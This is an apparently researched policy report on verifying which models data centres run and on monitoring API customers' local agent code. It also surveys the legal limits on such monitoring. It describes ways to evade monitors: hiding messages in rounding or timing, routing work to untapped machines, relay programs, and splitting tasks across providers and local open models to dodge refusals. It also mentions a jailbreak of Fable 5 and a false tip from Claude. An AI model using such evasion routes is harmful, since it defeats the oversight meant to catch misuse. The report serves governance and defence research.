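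Anyone can run such checks on an open-weight model, and customers already have reason to. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared companies serving its Kimi K2 model, some matched the reference version's use of tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. For a closed model, an inspector needs the secret weights and customers' prompts. A developer is very unlikely to send those to a foreign government, so the checks would have to take place inside the developer's own data centre.

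### One request through a monitored data centre

Cankaya's 2026 design is meant to let an outsider tell which model and code a machine is running, without needing a chip that both sides trust. It relies on network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The table shows how one customer's request moves through the system.

| Step | What happens | What the inspector receives |
|---|---|---|
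| Capture | The request enters a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the answer leaves by the same cable. The tap copies both, along with all other traffic, without interpreting them | Nothing yet |
| Commitment | The tap sends out fingerprints of the traffic. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes an index of what it contains | Fingerprints, and perhaps labels such as "answer to a prompt" |
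| Challenge | The inspector later picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data | Nothing new |
| Check | Isolated machines in the same building confirm that the data fits the fingerprints, run the model again and look for banned uses | Nothing new |
| Disclosure | The machines compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree | The fingerprints checked or, if something is wrong, a pointer to the suspicious data |

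The operator has to make sure the inspector's tap isn't secretly sending out customers' data. A glass splitter gives both sides a copy of everything the tap transmits. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope, which they can't do with a processor. The operator recalculates the fingerprints to confirm that the tap transmits nothing else, and retransmits the signal at altered times so that nobody can hide a message in the timing.

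The check uses at least three groups of machines, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They need fast AI chips to run the model again, but there may be no such chips that everyone fully trusts. Cankaya proposes giving the fast chip the customer's request but not the operator's recorded result, so the chip can't copy that result. A simpler, more trustworthy device then compares the chip's result with the recorded one.

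A check can fail in several ways. If the operator can't produce data that matches a fingerprint, it fails the challenge. If the second run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or its settings, or something may have broken. If the groups of machines disagree, no result leaves the building. The last two outcomes lead to an investigation, but Cankaya doesn't say what that would involve.

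Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has built the whole system, so these figures are targets. The system also needs guards, sensors and inspections to stop data from bypassing the taps. The second run could include a scaffold that ran inside the monitored group, but not one that ran on a customer's computer.

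Training is harder to monitor this way because the chips exchange far more data. Cankaya suggests tapping random links between them instead of recording everything. A reader of the draft pointed out on LessWrong that the inspector may also not know about every data centre. Cankaya agreed, and treats finding hidden ones as a separate problem.

### Readers' objections on speed and determinism

Unlike Karvonen and colleagues, Cankaya wants the second run to match the first exactly. Otherwise an operator could hide messages in small differences that look like rounding. To make an exact match possible, the operator would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the number of requests the machine processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has shown that a program can reproduce the arithmetic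 of a small model, Qwen3 4B, on different hardware, but has not yet made the program fast.

One reader objected that exact repetition requires every part of the system to behave predictably, including the mathematical libraries, the network software and each company's own code. A single unpredictable part would keep the results from matching, and any update could introduce one. The reader expected most work to slow down so much that companies would move it to unmonitored machines.

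Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under identical conditions, and that DeepSeek's code for its V4 model already does so even when the number of simultaneous requests changes. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the previous ones and an inspector can't easily repeat one alone. That distinction seems fair, because an operator can easily keep the records needed to repeat an answer, but nobody has shown that a company could do the same for all its training without losing speed.

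### What a random sample would catch

Nobody could afford to run everything twice, so inspectors would check a sample. Let *s* be the share of recorded jobs that they run again and *k* the number of jobs that broke the rules. If they choose jobs at random and recognise every violation they look at, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

With 1 per cent of jobs sampled and 300 that the operator ran without declaring their true nature, the chance is about 95 per cent:

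1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

With ten such jobs, it falls to about 10 per cent, and for a customer who asks one dangerous question, it is 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that the 300 jobs are in the record. If the operator ran them on a machine without a tap, the chance of finding them in the sample is zero, however large the sample is. It also assumes that the check never misses a violation. If inspectors recognised only half of the violations they looked at, the chance would fall to about 78 per cent:

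1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

Even 1 per cent of a large provider's requests is a lot to check. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. One per cent of those is about 170 million, so a check that was wrong once in a million would raise about 170 false alarms a day.

Inspectors can still put an upper limit on the share of violations with a much smaller sample. If they check 3,000 random requests and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of all requests broke the rules. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. But at 17 billion requests a day, 0.1 per cent is 17 million. That limit might be good enough for a rule against mass disinformation, but it would allow far too many violations of a rule against helping people make biological weapons.

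Readers of Cankaya's draft also worried about false alarms. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is fairly clear-cut, but deciding whether an answer counts as fraud or forbidden help requires judgement, and Cankaya would give much of this work to AI inspectors. Two readers argued that a cheater could hide among the inspectors' mistakes until the other side learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya proposes that, before the system starts, the parties measure typical errors and agree on how to investigate them. This would help with faulty equipment, but it is less convincing for disputes over what a conversation meant.

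### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for isolated machines with access to customers' data. The operator first gives the inspector a hash commitment to the model's weights. For each chosen request, the operator then proves that a model with those weights turned a committed input into a committed output. The inspector can verify the proof without seeing the weights or the text, or trusting the operator's chips.

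Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. The usual benchmark is zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Researchers disagree about what this figure covers. Ong and colleagues take it as the time for each token, and so estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. Cankaya writes that the 803 seconds covered one pass over 2,048 tokens. If so, an inspector who already has the finished answer needs only one proof for all of it.

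Even Cankaya's reading implies a slowdown of roughly 2,000 times. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token, and an A100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed manages about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ a second:

2 × 13 × 10⁹ × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ operations

5.3 × 10¹³ ÷ 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 0.43 seconds

803 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1,900

Checking only a sample of requests makes this more practical. One chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 of Cankaya's 200,000 chips could produce nearly 11,000. If all of them were valid, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rule. That could still be almost 5 million requests. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, but this extrapolates from measurements on models of up to 13 billion weights.

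These proofs have problems besides speed. They use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proof and the real machine may not give exactly the same output. Imitating the chip's rounding inside the proof would take more computation, and how to do it remains an open problem. Most systems also reveal the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret. A proof about one job also doesn't show that the machine did nothing else. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible later replacement for the isolated machines, with the network taps still in place.

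### Which methods are ready

Ansari's September 2026 survey rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen have building blocks that major providers already sell or operate. Most of these are ordinary features of a commercial API, such as counting tokens, limiting requests and filtering answers. They help a provider control its customers, but they don't let an outsider identify the model on a machine if its operator is lying.

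The methods that bear most directly on that question are less advanced. The table gives Ansari's ratings for them.

| Method | Readiness | Against a capable state that operates the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of which experts each request activates | 2 to 3 years | Inadequate |
| Power use for each request | Speculative | Inadequate |
| Attestation of the machine that runs the model | 2 to 3 years | Partial |
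| Hardware certificate for each answer | 5 to 10 years | Inadequate |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 5 to 10 years | Inadequate |
| Provider's signature on a model's reasoning and tool requests | Available | Partial |

Ansari rates none of the twenty methods as adequate against a capable state operator, and only one other, limits on the number of requests, as offering partial protection. Such a state can run a model on its own machines, where no commercial provider counts the tokens or filters the answers. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty as adequate against an ordinary customer with few resources.

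The twenty methods do not include re-execution or network taps. Cankaya designed the taps for this kind of opponent, but nobody will have a good basis for rating the system until someone builds it and experts try to defeat it.

Ansari's ratings are one person's judgement, based on documents that the four providers published by 22 May 2026. Ansari searched these for keywords and did not read them all in full. An engineer from outside the field independently rated the readiness of seven of the methods, agreeing with Ansari on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. Nobody repeated Ansari's ratings of how the methods perform against different opponents, which include the finding about states.

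## What reporting of API users' local code would involve

Network taps, attestation and re-execution all examine machines inside a data centre, but an API customer's scaffold often runs on the customer's own laptop or server, where neither the provider nor a government can see it.

No government appears to have published a detailed plan for requiring API customers to report the code they run locally. Cankaya's sample rule on hash commitments for scaffolds comes closest, but it is meant for monitored data centres, not customers' computers.

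### One request from a customer's agent

Suppose a small security firm has built an agent that looks for flaws in its clients' software. The agent's program sends the provider a request containing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools the model can call, such as "read a file" or "run a test". When the model requests a test of a particular file, the firm's program runs it on the firm's own machine rather than the provider's, and sends back the result in the next request. This loop may repeat hundreds of times.

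| Part of the exchange | What the provider sees | What the provider does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and history | The text that the customer's program sends | Whether the program cut, reworded or invented parts of it |
| Tools | Their names and descriptions, and when the model asks for them | The code behind each tool |
| Tool results | Whatever the program sends back | Whether the test really ran, and on whose software |
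| Customer | Account, payment details, internet address, time and size of each request | Who uses the customer's product, unless the customer passes this on |
| Rest of the agent | Nothing | The calling program, any other models it uses and what it does with the answer |

The same hacking request can be routine work or a crime, depending on who owns the software being tested. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a demonstration attack on a published flaw. A version for vetted defenders writes the attack but refuses to run it against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a small group for specialised work, runs the attack.

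Nothing in the request proves that the user has permission to attack the website. OpenAI expects to widen access as it becomes more confident about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check can establish only who the user is. The agent's code might help identify the targets, for instance if it lists them.

A customer can also divide a task so that no provider sees all of it. The program could get a plan from one company's model and the code from another's, and use an open-weight model on the customer's machine for any step the others refuse.

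### How long providers keep the requests

A provider can search for past misuse only in the records it has kept. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days and Google for up to 90, though OpenAI may keep them longer if the law or safety requires it. OpenAI's customers can also apply for zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or answers after it processes a request.

Anthropic tried a stricter policy with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and customers could not opt out. Those who used the model through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, had to set AWS to retain their data and share it with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted the records to study and stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

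Anthropic's data retention requirement lasted less than three months. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the company dropped it after business customers objected. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that it would keep offering zero retention for its most capable models. A government that wanted logs kept for longer would probably have to require this of every provider, because customers could otherwise switch to one that keeps less.

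Companies are also looking for ways to spot misuse without reading the logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation to appeal or help an investigation.

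An official who wanted to read a flagged conversation would therefore have to get it from the customer. Zero retention already has one exception, for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. American law requires providers to report such material, so OpenAI keeps the images for review whatever the customer's settings.

### Asking for a written description

The least intrusive way to learn more about local code is to have the customer fill out a form stating what the agent is for, which models and tools it uses, and what it may do without a person's approval. The customer would update the form when these change. Providers already ask for some of this. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* tells businesses to be ready to give accurate information about their activities or intended use of OpenAI.

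A form describing a customer's local code can reveal things that don't appear in the provider's logs, such as a second model from another company. The provider can also check the form against the customer's requests. If the form lists three tools and the requests offer the model a fourth, the provider can ask why. But dishonest customers will leave out the dangerous part, and others may forget to update the form.

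How much work reporting takes depends mostly on what counts as a change. A ten-person firm that changes its agent once every working day makes 250 changes a year. If one change a month is material, meaning that it adds a tool, switches to a new model or lets the agent do more without approval, a rule covering only material changes would give the firm 12 changes to report a year instead of 250.

| | Report every version | Report material changes only |
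|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 250 | 12 |
| Time to write them | 125 hours, at 30 minutes each | 24 hours, at 2 hours each |
| Time to decide whether a change counts | None | About 21 hours, at 5 minutes a day |
| Reports from 100,000 such firms | 25 million | 1.2 million |

Twenty-five million reports would be more than FinCEN received about large cash transactions in fiscal 2025. The second rule would produce far fewer reports, but the firm would spend almost half its time deciding what to report.

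The firm could also misjudge how much a change matters. Adding a thousand lines to redesign a screen may change nothing important, while deleting the one line that requires a person to approve each email could make the agent much more dangerous. Some agents also write notes and read them later, so their behaviour can change while the code stays the same.

### Committing to the code without showing it

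Hash commitments make it practical to record every version. The firm's software would fingerprint each version of the agent when it goes into use and send the fingerprint to the provider or a regulator. The firm would keep the code itself. With a common method that produces 32-byte fingerprints, a year's record would take up 8 kilobytes:

250 × 32 bytes = 8,000 bytes

If an incident later seemed to involve the firm, an inspector could demand its code from a particular date. If the firm couldn't produce matching code, it would fail the challenge, as an operator does in Cankaya's design. But a small firm that had lost an old version by accident would look as guilty as one that had destroyed it.

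The inspector learns very little until a challenge. But they could recognise an unmodified scaffold from a public website, because anyone can calculate its fingerprint. The firm could prevent this by adding a secret random number to the files before fingerprinting them.

A commitment proves that the firm had certain code on a certain date, but not that it ran that code. A criminal could commit to a harmless program and run another. In Cankaya's design, network taps supply an independent record to check against, and a provider's logs could partly serve that purpose here. An inspector could feed the logged answers and tool results into the disclosed program and see whether it produces the requests that the provider received. This would work only if the program behaved predictably and the logs still existed. The provider may have deleted them after 30 days, and would never have kept them for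 a customer with zero retention.

### Attesting the customer's machine

Attestation would link API requests to the code that sends them. The customer would run the agent in a trusted execution environment on its own machine, and the provider would answer requests only if the machine's signed statement of the code it was running matched an accepted version.

The provider would then know which program had sent a request, as long as the hardware was sound. The security firm might have to move its agent from staff laptops to servers with suitable chips. Somebody would also have to accept 250 new versions a year, and if each took even a day, the firm would always be running an outdated version.

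The statement would cover only the software inside the protected area. An accepted program could pass the model's answers to a program outside that area, or an employee could copy them from the screen. Many agents also load instructions and add-ons while they run, which a statement made at the start would not cover.

### Moving the code to the provider

The provider could instead require customers to run their agents on its servers. A customer would upload its program to an isolated area, and the provider would log the program's calls to the model and its connections to the outside world. The provider would learn more from this than from the other four methods, because it could read the code that actually ran and see the results of any tools that ran there.

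It also burdens customers the most. The security firm would have to show its methods to a company that may sell competing products, and connect that company's servers to its clients' systems, which some clients would refuse to allow. To switch providers, the firm would have to move the whole agent.

A customer could also defeat the arrangement with a few lines of code, by uploading a program that only passes messages to and from a much larger program on its own computers. The provider could block outside connections, but most agents need them to do useful work.

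### Inferring the code from traffic

Providers already look for misuse in the requests they receive. An automatic filter scores each request, and other systems look for patterns over time, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic still describes safeguards of this kind for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. OpenAI's examples of such misuse are people who repeatedly test its safeguards or work together through several accounts.

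The same data could support guesses about local code. Hundreds of requests at regular intervals, with the same instructions and a list of hacking tools, suggest that the customer is running an automated agent and hint at what it may be for. Customers would not have to fill in forms or install anything. But two different programs can send identical requests, and a customer who spread the work over many accounts would be harder to spot.

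As with forbidden jobs in a data centre, most alarms would be false because dangerous customers are rare. Suppose a provider screens a million accounts, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

0.99 × 100 = 99 dangerous accounts flagged

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless accounts flagged

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98 per cent

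Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If a reviewer spent an hour on each flag, the work would take about five people a full year.

A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct flags to about half if it made different mistakes from the first. Two filters that read the same text would probably make many of the same mistakes. Committed code would be better for the second check because it is separate evidence, but 9,999 harmless customers would then have to show their code to an inspector.

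The consequences of a flag therefore matter as much as the error rate. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the filter to block many requests that were probably harmless. Users find this annoying, but a wrongly blocked request only gets them a weaker answer. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if every flag sent a customer's source code to a government office.

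### Identity checks for sensitive abilities

So far, providers have put more effort into identifying customers than into examining customers' code. For some uses, Anthropic asks individuals for a passport, driving licence or national identity card and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Businesses also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

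OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open many accounts in the same name. Individuals who want its less restricted hacking features also need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements.

These checks give investigators a name and make it harder to take over someone else's account. They don't show what the customer's program does, and a verified firm may have thousands of users whom the provider has never checked.

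### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

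The order came in a letter of 12 June from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main instruction, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details.

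The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. On 30 June, it added that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic's existing identity checks would not have solved this, because they accept driving licences, which don't normally prove nationality. A foreign passport would not have been enough to identify a foreign person either, because the export rules' definition excludes lawful US residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Anthropic would also have had to know the status of everyone who used its API customers' products.

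The Commerce Department first relaxed the order for selected organisations. A second letter, dated 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees without a licence, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). This was much easier for Anthropic to comply with, because it only had to recognise the organisation rather than check each employee's papers. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

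On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which refers to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic maintained that the technique had revealed nothing special, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration attack.

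In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that letters of this kind don't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

The order's legal basis is doubtful. A user who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights, and BIS has long treated computing over a network as a service outside its rules. The department could argue that foreign companies copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. The Harvard essay gives reasons to doubt that this would succeed. The export rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a finished program even though someone could work out its source code with enough effort, so the possibility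 of copying does not seem to be enough. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. An order to report local code would need a different legal basis anyway, because it would demand information from customers instead of restricting what a provider may export.

### Duties on the people who build agents

Laws could place duties directly on downstream developers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. Ansari separately lists model developers, companies that serve models, people who fine-tune models or build scaffolds, and end users, because each can misuse a model in different ways. Ansari also summarises a proposal by Williams and colleagues, who consider downstream developers essential to governing AI. But they would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the model's original developer, and regulate downstream developers directly only later, if at all.

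That order makes sense because a handful of companies develop the leading models and a very large number build on them. Providers could pass some duties on through their contracts, for example by requiring their largest customers to keep every version of an agent for a year, commit to each one and report serious incidents. Officials would then ask for code only when they had a reason to, much as American investigators ask banks about named suspects.

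Customers who disliked these terms could switch to an open-weight model and run it themselves, with no provider to enforce a contract. The model would usually be less capable. That might deter a company that needs the best results, but not someone whose task an older model can do.

### Identifiers for agents

Other proposals would monitor an agent's actions instead of its code. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving agents identifiers so that people and services would know when they are dealing with an AI agent. An identifier could also point to a record of who built the agent and who runs it.

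In one version, a registry would give each agent a number and a secret key. When the agent used a website, it would present the number and sign its request with the key. If the agent caused harm, the site's owner could give the number to the registry, which would know whom to contact. This would cover part of what an API provider can't see, which is what happens after the model answers. Such a registry could have helped the Philadelphia police trace Claude's false tip sooner.

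Identifiers work best for agents whose owners have nothing to hide, because criminals could leave theirs out or steal someone else's. Websites could turn away agents without an identifier, but they can't always tell an agent from a person. A registry that could link an agent's visits across many sites would also hold a detailed record of its owner's business or private life.

### What happened when companies tried to scan devices

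Governments and companies have already argued about inspecting what people keep on their own devices. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple's staff would review an account only after about 30 matches, and the company estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year.

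Security researchers objected that a government could make Apple add other pictures to the list, such as political ones. Within weeks, researchers also produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for abuse material, including in encrypted messages. After three years of disagreement, the member states' governments adopted a position in November 2025 that left out compulsory scanning.

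Apple's task was technically easier than inspecting agents would be, because it was looking for copies of known images that are illegal everywhere it operates. There is no comparable list of forbidden scaffolds, and the same scaffold can find flaws for a hospital's security team or for a gang trying to extort the hospital. A filter would have to classify code by its purpose, which would produce many more errors than matching images.

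In other ways, reporting local code would be less intrusive. Most API customers are businesses that have agreed to a provider's terms, and a commitment covers one named program instead of a person's photos. The comparison with Apple becomes much closer if officials want proof that a customer has reported everything, because they would have to inspect the whole computer to establish that no other program on it is using the model's answers.

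## Privacy, trade secrets and limits on government searches

An official who searched a customer's whole computer to check a report on its code would also see emails, client files and anything else stored there. The law protects three interests in such information. Users want to keep what they tell a model private. Developers and their customers have trade secrets, such as a model's weights or the design of an agent. And everyone has an interest in being free from general searches, in which officials look through many people's papers hoping to find something.

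| What the government receives | Users' privacy | Trade secrets | Freedom from general searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a site that stores the weights | Hardly affected | Slightly affected | Hardly affected |
| A cloud customer's chip-hours | Hardly affected | Somewhat, since they hint at a company's plans | Somewhat, if every customer is included |
| A copy of the weights | Somewhat, since models can memorise personal data | Severely affected | Slightly affected |
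| An agent's source code | Usually slightly affected | Severely affected | Severely, if every customer has to supply it |
| A log of prompts and answers | Severely affected | Severely, for business users | Severely, if officials can search all users |

A rule that protects privacy may put trade secrets at risk. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that monitoring software on chips should collect only limited information, such as snapshots of a model's weights, and not the training data. That would protect the privacy of people described in the data, but the snapshots would contain the developer's most valuable secret.

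### Reporting duties and inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. In a criminal investigation, officials usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is good reason to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime. Regulators have more freedom to conduct searches.

The closest precedent for reports on AI is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, under which banks report large cash transactions. Its opponents argued that a bank keeping records on the government's orders acts as a government agent and so "seizes" its customers' records, according to a summary on Justia. A lower court struck down the duty to report domestic transactions, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld all the disputed duties (LAW.co's *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974)). Under the test the Court applied, an agency can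 demand information from a business if the agency has the authority to ask, the demand is definite enough and the information is reasonably relevant. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting duties could violate customers' privacy.

Inspections face a stricter test. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4 because hotels had no opportunity for "pre-compliance review" (SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015)). A hotel must be able to object to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. According to JD Supra, an officer could meet this requirement by issuing an administrative subpoena on the spot, which the hotel could then challenge.

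The US Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining. It refused to add hotels because they do not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", as the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reported. A data centre that stores a dangerous model might pose such a risk, but AI has no long history of close regulation. Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* argues that the ruling narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. A cautious legislature would therefore give AI companies a way to object before an inspection.

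A company could use the delay before a hearing to alter its records. Inspectors could prevent this by demanding a hash commitment to the records immediately and collecting the records themselves only after the hearing.

### Records that another company holds

Cloud companies and API providers hold much of the information that officials want about AI customers. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records and held that officials needed only a subpoena to get them (Tax Notes).

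The U.S. Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records from a wireless company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), it extended this to shorter periods. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then further data on nine of them, and finally three names.

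The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data revealed too little to count as a search, and that users had chosen to share the data with Google. The Court rejected both arguments. It compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Chatbot logs seem at least as private, but federal courts had apparently not ruled on them by May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The law firm Perkins Coie also calls the question open. Some courts still apply the old doctrine broadly. Fallon cites a Pennsylvania ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

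The Fourth Amendment probably still does not protect records of computing use. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, compares them to the phone numbers a customer dials, which the telephone company records for its own business. *Chatrie* did not overturn the earlier rulings on phone numbers and bank records. But Lu thinks encrypted content deserves protection because the customer has taken steps to hide it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees and argues that encryption resembles writing in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected.

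How the Fourth Amendment applies also depends on whether a law requires companies to report what they already know or to search for more. Google must report child abuse images that it finds, but it chooses to scan for them, so a federal appeals court treated the scan as a private search outside the Fourth Amendment. Lu warns that courts might treat cloud companies as government agents if the law ordered them to inspect customers' models. Appeals courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed, and the same dispute could arise over a flagged workload.

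### The federal law on stored communications

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 already limits what providers can give the government, whatever courts decide about the Constitution. It bars providers from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored communications, with some exceptions (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, 2010). It also bars them from volunteering customer records to the government, although officials can demand these with a subpoena or court order.

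Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers count as contents, so officials need a warrant to get them. Courts have long treated words typed into a search engine or a website's form as contents, even though a machine receives them. Federal investigators seem to agree, since the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok. OpenAI's policy is to release users' content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

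Another federal warrant instead sought to identify a user from a prompt. A suspect in a child exploitation case, known only by an online username, told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, the government got the warrant, requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt around 18 April.

Such "reverse" searches can quickly become routine. Google received its first warrant for phones near a crime scene in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn wants AI companies to refuse overbroad demands before prompt searches grow in the same way. To search everyone's prompts without warrants, a regulator would need Congress to change the Act, and the new law would face a Fourth Amendment challenge.

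### What happened to stored ChatGPT conversations

Once a company has stored information, others can demand it for purposes unrelated to why the company kept it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, as well as those of API customers, except customers with zero data retention.

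OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld it in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

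None of these users was a party to the case. The order overrode OpenAI's usual 30-day retention limit, but OpenAI stored no data for customers with zero retention, so there was nothing to preserve for them. If a monitoring law required providers to keep every prompt for a year, publishers in a future copyright case could request those prompts too.

Chat histories also turn up in criminal cases. The Congressional Research Service lists investigations of arson, fraud and vandalism in which officials sought or used them. Best Lawyers describes a ruling that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude.

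### Code as speech and secrets as property

Companies can also challenge a reporting requirement under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Lu explains that courts usually allow the government to compel commercial disclosures if they are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Requiring a cloud company to report that a customer used 1,000 chips for a month should pass this test, but requiring it to judge whether the customer's model could help with hacking might not, because the company would be giving an opinion. The cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 required such judgements.

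Forcing a company to write software is more serious. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write code that would bypass the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the dispute. Lu argues that a general duty to build a way around encryption would compel cloud companies to contradict their promises to customers, and would probably be unconstitutional. This argument is plausible but untested. However, courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and some scholars put encryption software in the second group.

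*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. By that reasoning, a scaffold written by a person would have a stronger claim to protection than the weights of the model it controls.

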